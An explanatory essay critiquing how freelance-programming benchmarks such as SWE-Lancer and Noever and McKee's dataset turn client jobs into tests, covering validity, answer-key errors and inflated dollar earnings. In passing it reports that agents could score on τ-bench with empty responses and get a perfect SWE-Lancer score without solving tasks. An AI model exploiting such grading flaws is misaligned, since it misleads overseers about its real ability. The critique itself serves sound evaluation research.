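# Can test-based benchmarks measure freelance programming work?

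## What does a freelance programming job involve, and how is it turned into a test?

Freelance programmers do jobs that last from a few hours to a few months, for clients they may never meet. Many find work on marketplaces such as Upwork and Freelancer.com, where a client posts a request, programmers bid for it, and the platform holds the money until the client approves the result. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write software, and researchers want to know how much of this work they could do. To compare models, researchers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Several benchmarks take their tasks from freelance jobs and use a program to run the model's code and check the output. Some also report how much money the model would have earned.

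A small invented example shows how a paid job becomes a test. The owner of a garden shop writes, "I need a script that cleans up my customer list." The list is a spreadsheet of about 2,000 rows that different part-time assistants typed in over eight years.

### From posting to payment

Freelancers first read the posting and submit proposals with a price and a delivery date, which can vary widely. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a company and hired programmers on Freelancer.com to see how they would store users' passwords. Fifteen developers applied for one version of the job, with quotes from €55 to €166 and time estimates from one day to fifteen.

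The shop owner picks a freelancer who asks for $120 and wants to know what counts as a duplicate. The owner replies that the same email address means the same customer, then remembers that some married couples share an address and says to leave those alone. Upwork advises both sides to have this conversation early. In its help page *Understanding milestones on fixed-price contracts*, it tells freelancers to agree on the work, the date, how revisions will be handled and "what success looks like" before they accept an offer.

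Clients do not mention every requirement early on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, analysed recorded conversations between Upwork clients and freelancers on software jobs worth at least $4,000. On average, 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time, and the rest later. Those jobs were much bigger than a customer list, and the timestamps do not show when anyone began to code, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long clients keep adding requirements.

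The client and the worker also choose between an hourly rate and a fixed price. Upwork recommends an hourly rate when the deliverable (whatever the worker hands over to the client) is hard to define in advance, and a fixed price when the goals are clear. The owner chooses a fixed price and splits the job into two milestones, which are pieces of work with their own date and payment. The first is $80 for the script and the cleaned list, and the second is $40 for a printed contact sheet to keep by the till. Upwork collects the first $80 from the owner before work begins and holds it.

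Two days later the freelancer submits the first milestone. The duplicates are gone, but the phone numbers have lost their leading zeros because the script read them as ordinary numbers. The freelancer has also removed a column of notes ("no deliveries before noon"), thinking it was clutter. The owner asks for the zeros and the notes back. After seeing the list sorted by surname, the owner also realises that sorting by town would suit the delivery round, and asks for that too.

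The new order could be seen as a correction or as extra work. Upwork tells freelancers to keep to the agreed scope and to have the client update the milestone if the project changes. When Naiakshina and colleagues asked freelancers for secure password storage after a first delivery, one wanted another €20, while another called the change "a piece of cake" and made it badly in ten minutes.

Acceptance is the client's decision that the deliverable is good enough to pay for. According to Upwork's *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*, the client has 14 days to approve the work or request changes, and each resubmission starts a new 14 days. The client can also pay less than the agreed sum, add a bonus, or cancel, in which case the freelancer has seven days to dispute it. If the client doesn't respond within the 14 days, the work counts as approved. The freelancer can withdraw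 the money after a further five-day security hold. Payment is therefore fairly loose evidence of quality, since a client can accept work without having looked at it, and one who cannot read code may accept anything that seems to run.

### The same job as a benchmark task

Suppose a researcher wants to give this job to several language models and compare them. Each model will work as an agent, meaning that it runs in a loop with tools that let it read files, run code and revise its work. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and budget is called a scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that any score measures the model and the scaffold together.

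The garden shop's posting can't be used as a test as it stands. By Anthropic's standard, two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task, and they could easily disagree about whether a customer list is clean. For *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 322 Upwork jobs, freelancers checked each posting for completeness, and their instructions required "NO substantial follow-up questions". The benchmark also excludes hourly contracts and those with more than one milestone. The garden shop's job would fail both the completeness check and the contract restrictions.

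The alternative is to rewrite the job, as the researchers David Noever and Forrest McKee did with their postings. A rewritten request might read: "Write a Python script that reads customers.csv, which has five columns: name, email, phone, town and date of last change. Treat two rows as the same customer if their email addresses match, ignoring capitals. Keep the row with the latest date. Save the result as cleaned.csv, with the same columns, sorted by name." SWE-Lancer, another benchmark, draws its coding tasks from paid changes to one company's existing software.

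That request can be read in only one way, which the researcher chose. It treats each couple with a shared address as a single customer, the opposite of what the owner said when the freelancer asked. It also omits the notes column, because the owner sensibly did not attach the list to a public posting and the researcher never knew the column existed. Yi and colleagues' annotators were similarly restricted. For privacy, they saw the posting and its attachments but none of the messages that followed.

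The real list holds the phone numbers of 2,000 strangers, so the researcher invents a dozen rows for the test, much as Li and colleagues replaced their clients' records with synthetic ones. The invented rows contain only the kinds of mess the researcher thought of. If the researcher is American and types numbers like 555-0102, none of the test phone numbers begin with a zero.

The task must also specify the output format, including the file name, so that the marking program can find the file. Anthropic gives the example of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An audit found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail.

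Last, the researcher writes the test cases, and four are enough here. Each test case is either an input with its expected output or a scripted check, and a program can grade either kind as pass or fail.

| Input | Expected output | Decided on the owner's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| Two rows with the same email address, one in capitals | One row | An address identifies a customer, couples included |
| Two rows with the same address, different phone numbers and different dates | The newer number | The older number is worthless |
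| A row with no email address | The same row | Customers without email are worth keeping |
| A file with column headings and no customers | The headings alone, and no crash | Nothing the owner would ever have raised |

A script that strips leading zeros passes all four tests, although the owner would send it back. Another script might keep the couples apart, restore the zeros and save everything as an Excel workbook that the owner can open with a double click. It would fail all four tests because the marking program wouldn't find cleaned.csv.

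If the deliverable had been a web page where the owner uploads the list, the researcher could instead have written an end-to-end test: a script that operates the finished application as a user would, by opening the page, uploading a file, pressing the button and examining the result. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from unit testing, which checks individual functions, and recommend that an end-to-end test exercise every relevant part of the code.

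The researcher could instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to mark the work. Yi and colleagues used 5 to 20 criteria per job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A job counts as complete only if the work meets every critical and important criterion. A rubric for the customer list could include "keeps every column of the original", which is closer to the owner's concerns than anything in the table. It could not include "looks professional", because the instructions ban subjective words and call for criteria that a grader can verify within a minute or two. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that meeting such a rubric is not the same as client acceptance, which also depends on taste, polish and communication.

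### Why a program does the marking

The case for automated grading is strong, first because it is much cheaper than human grading. Li and colleagues ran nine models on 100 tasks each, producing 900 deliverables. At 15 minutes each, a human grader would need 225 hours, and more whenever a company released a new model. A test program can grade them all for almost nothing. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a careful researcher runs each task several times, which adds to the grading. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of passing a task on any one attempt has only about a 42% chance of passing three times in a row.

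A program also gives the same verdict on the same output every time, provided the test is stable, and anyone who doubts the score can rerun it. Human graders may judge the same output differently. Yi and colleagues, who paid expert freelancers to grade, acknowledge that they had not measured how often two graders would agree.

The marking is objective, but to write the first test case, somebody had to decide how to treat couples with one email address. A reader of the final score will never see that decision.

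### What the score is a score of

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed it for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The review found that 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

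A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. None of the four test cases depends on asking the owner a question, so an agent that never asks loses no marks. A test can also reward something other than the ability, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a script that ignores the customers and always writes out the headings passes the fourth test case. Zhu and colleagues found the same fault on a larger scale in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible because the ticket is not refundable. An agent that returned empty responses "solved" 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability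 in question.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, observes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically covering too little of its subject. A test's validity also depends on what someone concludes from the score. Four passes out of four are decent evidence that a model can write a script to a tight specification, but weak evidence that it could have earned the garden shop's $120.

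### Four things the rewriting removed

That specification leaves out four parts of the contract work that the $120 pays for: ambiguity, unstated requirements, iteration with the client, and creative judgement. They are easy to confuse because mishandling any of them can lead a client to say "that isn't what I wanted". But they require different skills, and a benchmark could restore one without the others.

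A request is ambiguous when the client's words have more than one reading. "Cleans up" could mean removing duplicates, correcting spelling or deleting customers who have not bought anything since 2019. The client knows which one is meant and would say so if asked. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheapest models they tried, on 100 tasks. It passed 6 when working from incomplete requests, 49 after putting questions to a language model playing the client, and 75 with the complete requirements in writing. The incomplete requests also left out needs that the client had not mentioned at all, so the gain is not due to resolving ambiguity alone.

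An unstated requirement is something the client needs but did not write down, and the client would reject work that lacked it. The posting does not mention phone numbers, let alone their leading zeros. Asking the owner may not help, because the owner has never had reason to think about how software stores a phone number, so the freelancer has to supply that knowledge. Many freelancers fail to do this. In the password study, 13 of the 21 freelancers who were asked to store passwords securely did so at the first attempt, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not asked. Naiakshina and colleagues accepted only working code, so the insecure versions would also have passed a test of whether users could register. Clients often cannot notice such a problem themselves. *Security in Online Freelance Software Development* (2023) describes clients with little technical knowledge who struggle to discuss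 security with the people they hire.

Sorting by town is an example of iteration. The owner only wanted it after seeing the first delivery, so no question on the first day would have brought it out. Here the programmer must be able to change finished work without breaking it, and to tell a correction from a request for new work. A test suite written in advance can't test these abilities. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built around interactive coding sessions, cites requirements introduced late in a session as one reason why running tests is not enough to score an agent.

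Suppose the contact sheet for the till lists every customer correctly, by town, but the owner says it looks like a tax form. Even if the owner describes the problem at length, two good designers may disagree about whether the next version solves it, so there is no expected output to test against. Benchmark builders tend to exclude or rework jobs that depend on this kind of creative judgement. Li and colleagues excluded design-oriented jobs that were hard to evaluate objectively. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, sends back any task that could be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks correct, and the task is reworked until it produces something checkable. The contact sheet test would probably be reduced to checking for a heading for each town.

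These categories are not always distinct. If the script had put every name in block capitals, the owner might call that a mistake any competent person would have avoided, or might just find it ugly. The first complaint could become a fifth test case, but the second would be hard to write as a test.

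## What happens when job postings are rewritten as testable exercises?

The garden shop's request became a single exercise. In *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, Noever and McKee (2025) rewrote more than a thousand postings in a similar way, put a price on each, and added up what four language models would have earned. The best of the four, Claude 3.5 Haiku, solved 78.7% of the tasks and would have earned $1.52 million. Noever and McKee took the idea of measuring performance in dollars from *SWE-Lancer*, by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, which uses real Upwork jobs and payouts. They wanted a benchmark that anyone could rerun without hand grading.

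### From 9,193 postings to 1,115 tasks

The benchmark draws on a public dataset of 9,193 postings from the data-analysis section of Freelancer.com. Each posting has a title, a description, skill tags and usually a minimum and maximum budget. Noever and McKee excluded hourly jobs, jobs without a clear price, and kinds of work that tests can't easily grade, such as interface design and consulting. They converted the remaining prices to US dollars. About one posting in eight remained in the benchmark.

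The researchers then had to turn each job description into an exercise with a right answer. Simple rules based on the job title and tags automated part of this work. In one example, a posting called "Data Entry - 2" with the tags "excel" and "data processing" becomes a request for a Python script that reads an Excel file and processes it in a specified way, with a sample file and the expected output. The title and tags contain almost no information about what the client wanted, so most of that task would have to come from the person or program filling in the template.

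Another client wanted a phone app that used federated learning, a way of training a model across many devices without collecting their data in one place. Noever and McKee reduced jobs like this to a core component, perhaps one algorithm or one data transformation, so the task no longer involved building the app. Each task has a single objective, includes all the information the model being tested needs, and comes with about four test cases. They compare the difficulty to that of an easy or medium exercise on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews.

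Noever and McKee thought the clients' budgets were too noisy to use as prices, since a budget may be "an arbitrary guess by the client", so they trained a random forest to predict prices instead. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to estimate a job's price, and the forest averages the estimates. Here the questions could only be about skill tags, five for each job. On postings held back from training, the predictions accounted for about 65% of the variation in price, which is respectable for so little information. Tags like "machine learning" tended to go with higher prices than "data entry".

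The price attached to each exercise is for the original job. When a phone app is reduced to one algorithm, there is less work to do, but the tags and price stay the same.

Each model got one attempt at each task, with no tools or internet access, so it could not run its code, see a test fail and fix the bug as a freelancer would. Noever and McKee describe the models as autonomous agents, although each one only wrote an answer for a program to mark. If the answer was code, the program ran it and checked the output. It compared numbers and text with a stored answer, allowing for small differences in format. A model earned the task's full price if it passed every test case and nothing otherwise.

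### The scores in May 2025

All four models were small even for their time, and several generations have followed, so the results are out of date. The last column shows each model's average earnings per solved task.

| Model | Tasks solved | Test cases passed | "Earnings" | Average price of a solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 877 (78.7%) | 93.6% | $1,521,617 | $1,735 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 862 (77.3%) | 93.3% | $1,491,372 | $1,730 |
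| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 764 (68.5%) | 89.9% | $1,327,080 | $1,737 |
| Mistral 7B | 474 (42.5%) | 79.5% | $702,372 | $1,482 |

When Claude or GPT-4o-mini failed a task, it usually failed only one test case. Noever and McKee attribute most of these failures to formatting errors, such as the wrong units or number of decimal places, and to code that worked on small inputs but timed out on large ones. They think a second attempt would have fixed many of these failures. Mistral's mistakes were more varied, and it often got one step of a task right but the next one wrong.

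They also estimate that a competent engineer would solve 95% or more, and conclude that Claude was approaching human level on well-specified tasks. They do not report testing this estimate with engineers.

### A job vacancy becomes an hour-long quiz

The paper's appendix contains one complete record, from the client's posting to the test. The posting advertises for a "Celonis Subject Matter Expert" at one of the Big Four accounting and consulting networks. Celonis is software that reconstructs how a company's processes run from the records its business systems keep. The team uses it to work out where companies that are short of cash have money tied up, such as in unpaid invoices, and to design ways to free it. The ideal candidate would know Python and the database language SQL, understand how the business software SAP organises its data, be interested in corporate finance and be able to explain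 technical problems to people without a technical background. The budget was €20,000 to €50,000.

The posting describes "a permanent contract", with a screening call and two interviews before any offer, so it is not for a freelance job. Work on Freelancer.com typically consists of one-off tasks that take a few hours or days, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of how generative AI affects hiring there. The posting is also for a consulting job, one of the categories that Noever and McKee say their method excludes.

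The benchmark turns the vacancy into a 60-minute test. According to the introduction, the test has four multiple-choice questions and four "string transformations", in which the candidate turns one piece of text into another, but the appendix includes only three of the multiple-choice questions. One string problem lists three purchase orders with their dates and statuses. The candidate must count the orders, the different dates and the approved orders, so the answer is "3,2,1". In another, the candidate picks out the processes that took longer than 200 milliseconds from a list of four. The other two involve subtracting clock times.

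Very little of the job is left when a posting is rewritten as a testable exercise. A consultant would have to get hold of a client's SAP data, find out which parts were reliable, and decide what to measure. They would then have to deal with the finance department's objections to the first version, which might be justified. A model taking the test never opens Celonis or SAP, and it doesn't need to write a program because it can produce "3,2,1" by reading the line.

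The rewriting also settled a question that a good analyst would have raised, which is whether a timestamp records the start or the end of a step. In the last string problem, a purchase goes through four steps, each with one timestamp, and the candidate calculates how long each step took. The review has the timestamp 11:30 and the approval 14:15, and the expected answer assigns the 165 minutes between them to the approval. That is right if the timestamps record when a step finished. If they record when it started, the 165 minutes belong to the review, and a consultant who got this wrong would tell the client to speed up the wrong department. The instructions specify which subtraction to do, so the model doesn't have to work out what the timestamps mean.

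Even the pricing data look wrong. The posting is tagged Python, SQL, Tableau, Power BI and SAP, but the record's pricing block lists five other skills: SPSS statistics, statistical analysis, statistics, data processing and Excel. None of those appears anywhere in the posting, so if the random forest used them, it estimated the price from the wrong skills.

### Is the answer key right?

One of the multiple-choice questions is about Tableau, a program for charting business data. The candidate has to choose the calculation for a running total that starts again at the beginning of each month. The four options are:

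- A: `WINDOW_SUM(Amount)`
- B: `RUNNING_SUM(Amount)`
- C: `TOTAL(Amount)`
- D: `WINDOW_SUM(Amount, 0, LAST(), MONTH)`

The answer key gives D, which is wrong. In Tableau's *Table Calculation Functions*, `WINDOW_SUM` takes an expression and, optionally, a start and an end, with no fourth argument for a month. Deleting the month doesn't fix the formula, because a window from 0 to `LAST()` adds up the current row and all later ones. For daily sales of 10, 20 and 30, the shortened formula gives 60, 50, 30 instead of the running total of 10, 30, 60.

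Option B uses `RUNNING_SUM`, Tableau's function for a running total. The function does not restart every month by itself, but Tableau's *Table Calculation Types* describes a "Restarting every" setting that makes a running total do this. B is therefore the closest of the four options, although Tableau's own examples would also put the amount inside a `SUM`. A candidate who knew Tableau well would probably choose B and be marked wrong.

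The answer key is also doubtful for a second question, about which SQL function finds a median duration in Celonis. The key accepts `PERCENTILE_CONT(0.5)` and rejects `MEDIAN` because `MEDIAN` is not a standard SQL function. Celonis has its own query language, however, and Celonis' *MEDIAN*, a page from the company's function library, documents a function with that name. The key's reason is defensible for SQL in general. The two functions can also give different results. For the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the Celonis function returns 3, because it takes the upper of the two middle values, while `PERCENTILE_CONT(0.5)` returns 2.5.

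The listed answers are correct for the remaining multiple-choice question, on deleting incomplete rows in Python, and for all four string problems. But each string problem consists of an input, an expected output and an "explanation", and only the explanation tells the candidate what to do. In two of the four, the explanation also contains the answer. Noever and McKee describe their prompts only in general terms, so it is unclear whether the models saw the explanations or got their instructions some other way.

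How much the Tableau error mattered depends on which questions counted. The results cover 4,460 test cases, exactly four per task, but this record refers to eight questions. If only the string problems counted, the error had no effect. If the multiple-choice questions counted, a model had to give the wrong answer about Tableau to be paid for the task. One record can't show how common such errors are, but even rare ones can matter because a model must pass all four test cases. If one answer in fifty were wrong, with the errors scattered at random, a model that answered every question correctly would still fail almost 8% of the tasks.

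### Programs or quiz questions?

The body of the paper is about programs and their tests, but the appendix contains a quiz. The pattern of failures gives some evidence of which of these most of the 1,115 tasks resemble, though Noever and McKee do not use it this way.

Four tests of one program tend to pass or fail together. A script with a misspelt column name, for example, crashes on every input and fails all four. Four separate quiz questions have much less in common, so a model that gets one wrong may well get the other three right.

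GPT-4o-mini passed 93.3% of its test cases, and each task had four. If each test case independently had a 93.3% chance of passing, the chance of passing all four in a task would be 0.933⁴, or about 75.8%, which is 845 of the 1,115 tasks. The same reasoning gives the number of tasks with one failure, two failures and so on. At the opposite extreme, all four test cases in a task would always pass or fail together.

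| Failed test cases in the task | GPT-4o-mini's tasks | If the four were independent | If the four always went together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 862 | 845 | 1,040 |
| 1 | 212 | 243 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 26 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

The real results are close to the independent case. They aren't identical to it: 41 tasks have two or more failures where independence would give about 27, so some tasks were harder than others. The effect is small, however. On a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that a task's test cases always go together, GPT-4o-mini's results come to about 0.05. Qwen's come to 0.09 and Mistral's to 0.05. (Claude's figures are less useful here because they conflict. Its failures per task add up to 269, but the reported total is 287.)

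Noever and McKee miscalculate how many more tasks Claude solved than Mistral. Claude passed 629 more test cases, which they divide by four to get roughly 157 extra tasks. The actual difference was 403 tasks. Dividing by four would work if each failing program failed all four of its tests, but the failures were mostly one to a task.

Mistral's result is perhaps the most telling. The small model wrote its answers without being able to test them, yet it failed all four test cases on only 6 of 1,115 tasks. If most of these tasks had required a working script, it would probably have failed all four far more often, because more of its scripts wouldn't have run.

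This pattern could have other causes. A task might ask for four separate functions and test each once, which is real programming but would produce results like those of four separate questions. Or the tests might mostly use unusual inputs, so that a decent program passes three and fails the fourth. The timeouts that Noever and McKee describe are failures of this kind, and they are evidence that at least some tasks involved running code. Wrong answers in the key would also make single test cases fail more or less at random. Still, separate quiz items seem the most likely explanation for most of the benchmark, because the one record printed in full is a quiz. Noever and McKee have made the task file public, so counting its question types would settle the matter.

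The freelance benchmark grew out of an earlier one based on exams. In *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset*, Noever and Ciolino (2023) gave language models 1,149 practice exams for professional certificates, in subjects from cloud computing to wine. Every question was multiple choice, and the pass mark was 70%. The Celonis quiz also has a passing score of 70, and the freelance tasks are in the same online repository as the exams.

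Noever and Ciolino (2023) did collect human scores for that earlier project, in *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing*. They gave 100 of the exam questions to volunteers from their own network and to paid online workers. The volunteers averaged 73.7 and the paid workers 43.4, with individual scores from 23 to 92. These people were not specialists in every subject, so the result does not refute the 95% estimate for engineers on the freelance tasks, but it does suggest that the estimate should have been checked.

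If the tasks are mostly quizzes, the headline score depends heavily on how many questions make up a "job", and nothing about freelance work determines that number. At 93.3% accuracy, GPT-4o-mini would solve about 87% of the jobs if each had two questions instead of four, and about 57% if each had the eight questions promised in the Celonis record.

### Where does the $1.6 million come from?

Noever and McKee give an average task price of $306 and a median of about $250. At $306 each, 1,115 tasks would total about $341,000, but they put the total at roughly $1.6 million, nearly five times as much. They also report that Claude's $1.52 million for 877 solved tasks averages $1,735 per task, and they do not comment on the conflict with $306.

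A few very high prices could account for the difference. The stated range is from $50 to "$5,000+", but the Celonis vacancy has a budget of up to $54,700 after conversion. Noever and McKee also say they "capped" the price at the client's maximum where the random forest might set it too low for an unusually well-paid job. A cap can't raise a price that is too low. If they meant that they replaced the prediction with the client's maximum, about 23 jobs like the Celonis one would lift the total from $341,000 to $1.6 million. This is a guess, but if it's correct, a couple of dozen tasks account for most of the money in the benchmark.

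The $1.6 million total is probably too low. If it were right, the 238 tasks that Claude failed would be worth about $78,000 altogether, or roughly $330 each, less than a fifth of the average for the tasks it solved. That would be odd, since Noever and McKee expect the expensive tasks to be harder. Claude, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen also solved quite different numbers of tasks, yet the average value of a solved task was between $1,730 and $1,737 for all three. If the whole benchmark averaged about the same, it was worth some $1.93 million, and Claude earned 79% of the money for solving 79% of the tasks, whereas the paper reports that it earned 95%.

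So the dollar amounts add little to the count of tasks solved, and they can lead to comparisons that the tasks don't support. Noever and McKee compare Claude's earnings to the work of dozens of people, but one of the jobs behind that comparison is a one-hour quiz priced at what looks like a year's salary.

### An optimistic picture and a useful ranking

Noever and McKee acknowledge that real requirements can be vague or change, that clients change their minds, and that their own tasks begin and end within a single prompt and response. They say their results "likely paint an overly optimistic picture" of an AI freelancer's abilities. They suggest adding tasks that require the model to request missing information, jobs with several stages, and some subjective grading by people or by a model trained to stand in for the client.

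The scores overstate the models' freelance ability, because the exercises are much easier than the jobs they came from. Noever and McKee describe the scores as an upper bound on what the models could do if everything about a task were explicit, but even for small, clear tasks the scores may be too low. Models that could run their own code would have caught some of their bugs, and Noever and McKee say that a conversation with feedback could improve the results dramatically.

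Their main defence is that the benchmark still works for comparing models, because all four were given the same tasks under the same conditions. This is convincing for the large gaps. Claude solved 403 more tasks than Mistral, and no plausible number of bad answer keys would reverse that order. But Claude and GPT-4o-mini were only 15 tasks (1.3 percentage points) apart, and two equally good models could easily differ by 1.8 points by chance on a set this size, or somewhat less if they tend to fail the same tasks. The ranking also covers only clear requests, so it can't show which of the four would cope best with a vague one.

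Noever and McKee hope others will use the benchmark to track progress, since any improvement in a model should raise its score. This works only while the models are less accurate than the answer key. On the printed Tableau question, a better model is more likely to disagree with the key and be marked wrong.

Few researchers seem to have taken up Noever and McKee's invitation. In March 2026, the paper index UPDF AI showed no citations of their work. Automatic counts miss some citations, and someone may have used the task file without writing about it.

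## What do SWE-Lancer's dollar earnings measure?

SWE-Lancer uses the amounts clients paid, whereas Noever and McKee predicted what each of their exercises was worth. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total. They range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 new features. The researchers work at OpenAI, which released the benchmark in February 2025.

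About half of the tasks involve writing code. The model gets the company's existing code and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. According to DX's newsletter article *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?*, some of these jobs would take a person 15 minutes and others several weeks. OpenAI paid 100 professional engineers to write and check the tests. The other tasks are management tasks, in which the model reads several freelancers' proposals for the same job and picks one. Its answer counts as correct if it matches the original manager's choice.

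### A real codebase and a settled request

The public tasks in Miserendino and colleagues' SWE-Lancer benchmark all come from one client, Expensify, which makes an app for business expenses. A version of the benchmark for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has 198 coding tasks and 265 management tasks from Expensify's open-source code.

In an invented example, a user of such an app enters a taxi fare in euros and switches the currency to dollars, but the total at the bottom of the page doesn't change. An exercise version of this job would be a short function that converts one currency into another, with four inputs and four expected outputs. In the real job, the programmer first has to find which of the app's many files causes the bug, then fix it without breaking anything else that uses the same total. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the models in OpenAI's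 first tests could often find the faulty code but struggled to work out the underlying cause and fix it completely. A single-function exercise would probably not reveal that weakness.

An end-to-end test for the taxi fare would open the app in an automated browser, enter the fare, switch the currency and read the total. It wouldn't matter where in the code the agent made the fix, whereas a unit test can fail a correct fix because it is in a different function. End-to-end tests are slow, however. In the Inspect version, rebuilding the app, starting it and running the browser script takes three to four minutes per task.

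These tests can also cover user interface work, which Noever and McKee left out. DX reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 31.7% of the interface tasks, while GPT-4o solved 2.4%.

Most of the decisions about a job have been made before it enters the benchmark. For example, an app could convert a taxi fare at today's exchange rate or at the rate on the day of the ride. A freelancer could ask Expensify which to use, but the agent has nobody to ask, and the engineer who wrote the test has already chosen one.

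The closest thing to a reply is the benchmark's "user tool", which lets the agent run a script that operates the modified app through the same steps as the final test. OpenAI's o1 did better with this tool, according to TechTalks' *Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperforms GPT-4o and o1 in software engineering* (2025). Giving the agent this tool is reasonable, since a freelancer would also try out the app before submitting a fix. But the agent learns only how the app behaves, not which exchange rate Expensify wants.

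Expensify is also an easy client in that it makes software. Unlike the garden shop's owner, its staff can presumably describe a bug in terms a programmer can act on, and can read the code they get back.

### From a quarter of the coding tasks to four fifths

OpenAI tested three models at launch, and the best was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DX reports that Claude solved 21.1% of the coding tasks and 47% of the management tasks on the full benchmark, and earned about $403,000. OpenAI released only part of the benchmark, called SWE-Lancer Diamond. McKay puts its value at $500,800 in *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks*. Miserendino and colleagues report that Claude solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks on Diamond, and earned about $208,000.

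All three models did better on management than on coding. DX suggests that AI might therefore help engineering teams with code review and design decisions before it could reliably write complex code. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model that picks blindly among four proposals will agree with the manager a quarter of the time, while blind guessing almost never fixes a bug. GPT-4o's 37% on the public management tasks may therefore be less impressive than it looks next to its 8% on coding. Agreement with the manager is also an imperfect standard, since two of the proposals may have been equally good.

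OpenAI soon switched from dollars to percentages when reporting SWE-Lancer coding scores. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), from August, gives results in dollars. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), from November, and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), from February, use percentages.

| Date | Model | Result on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4o | 8.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% |
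| August 2025 | o3 | $86,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $112,000 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex | 66.3% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 79.9% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.0% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.4% |

The two dollar figures show one drawback of the earnings metric. To turn them into percentages, a reader would need the combined price of the public coding tasks, and the August announcement doesn't give it. (The $500,800 includes the management tasks.)

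The 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex seems to be the latest SWE-Lancer score OpenAI has published. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) leave the benchmark out of their tables of coding results. Newer models would probably score higher.

The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI updated the tasks in July 2025 so that agents no longer needed an internet connection, which had been a major cause of variation in the results. The number of tasks has also changed, and the developers of the Inspect version dropped three more coding tasks because of problems with them. With about 200 tasks, two equally good models can easily differ by four percentage points by chance. This may be why GPT-5.2-Codex scored below the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

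The rise from 26% to 81% is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from newer models having seen the answers in training, since Expensify's public code includes the fixes it paid freelancers for. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, another public coding benchmark, partly for this reason (OpenAI, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It is unclear how much such exposure affects SWE-Lancer results.

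SWE-Lancer's grading is also flawed. In a 2025 audit, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could get a perfect score without solving any of the tasks. OpenAI didn't mention this flaw in its note on the July update, so it may or may not have been fixed.

### Do harder jobs pay more?

Miserendino and colleagues calculate a model's earnings by adding up the prices of the tasks it solved. In symbols, the earnings are p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ, where pᵢ is the price of task i and sᵢ is 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it didn't. Dividing the earnings by the total price of all the tasks gives a pass rate in which expensive tasks count for more.

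It makes sense to weight the tasks in some way, because a plain tally counts a $50 bug fix the same as a $32,000 feature, which presumably takes far more work. McKay calls the dollar figure "a more tangible measure" of what AI is worth in the coding workforce.

Prices are a good measure of difficulty only if models tend to fail the more expensive tasks, and the launch results suggest they didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.7% of the 1,488 tasks, or about 501, and earned $403,000, an average of about $800 per solved task. The 987 tasks it failed were worth about $597,000, or roughly $600 each.

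The management tasks could explain some of this difference, because Claude did better on them and they may have had higher prices. To explain all of it, they would need to account for about three quarters of the money but only half of the tasks. The more expensive kind of task would then also be the easier kind. If they accounted for less of the money, Claude must have done better on expensive tasks than on cheap ones of the same kind. Either way, higher-priced tasks were not generally harder for this model. Price might still rise with difficulty among the coding tasks, which are the only ones in OpenAI's later announcements.

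Price doesn't reliably track difficulty because clients mostly pay for a person's time. Changing the wording of a button on 200 screens might take a freelancer two days and a model a few minutes. Both might fail to fix a rare crash, even if the fix is only one line.

The prices of the management tasks are also odd because each task seems to carry the price of the whole job. If so, a model can "earn" hundreds of dollars by choosing a proposal, without writing any code.

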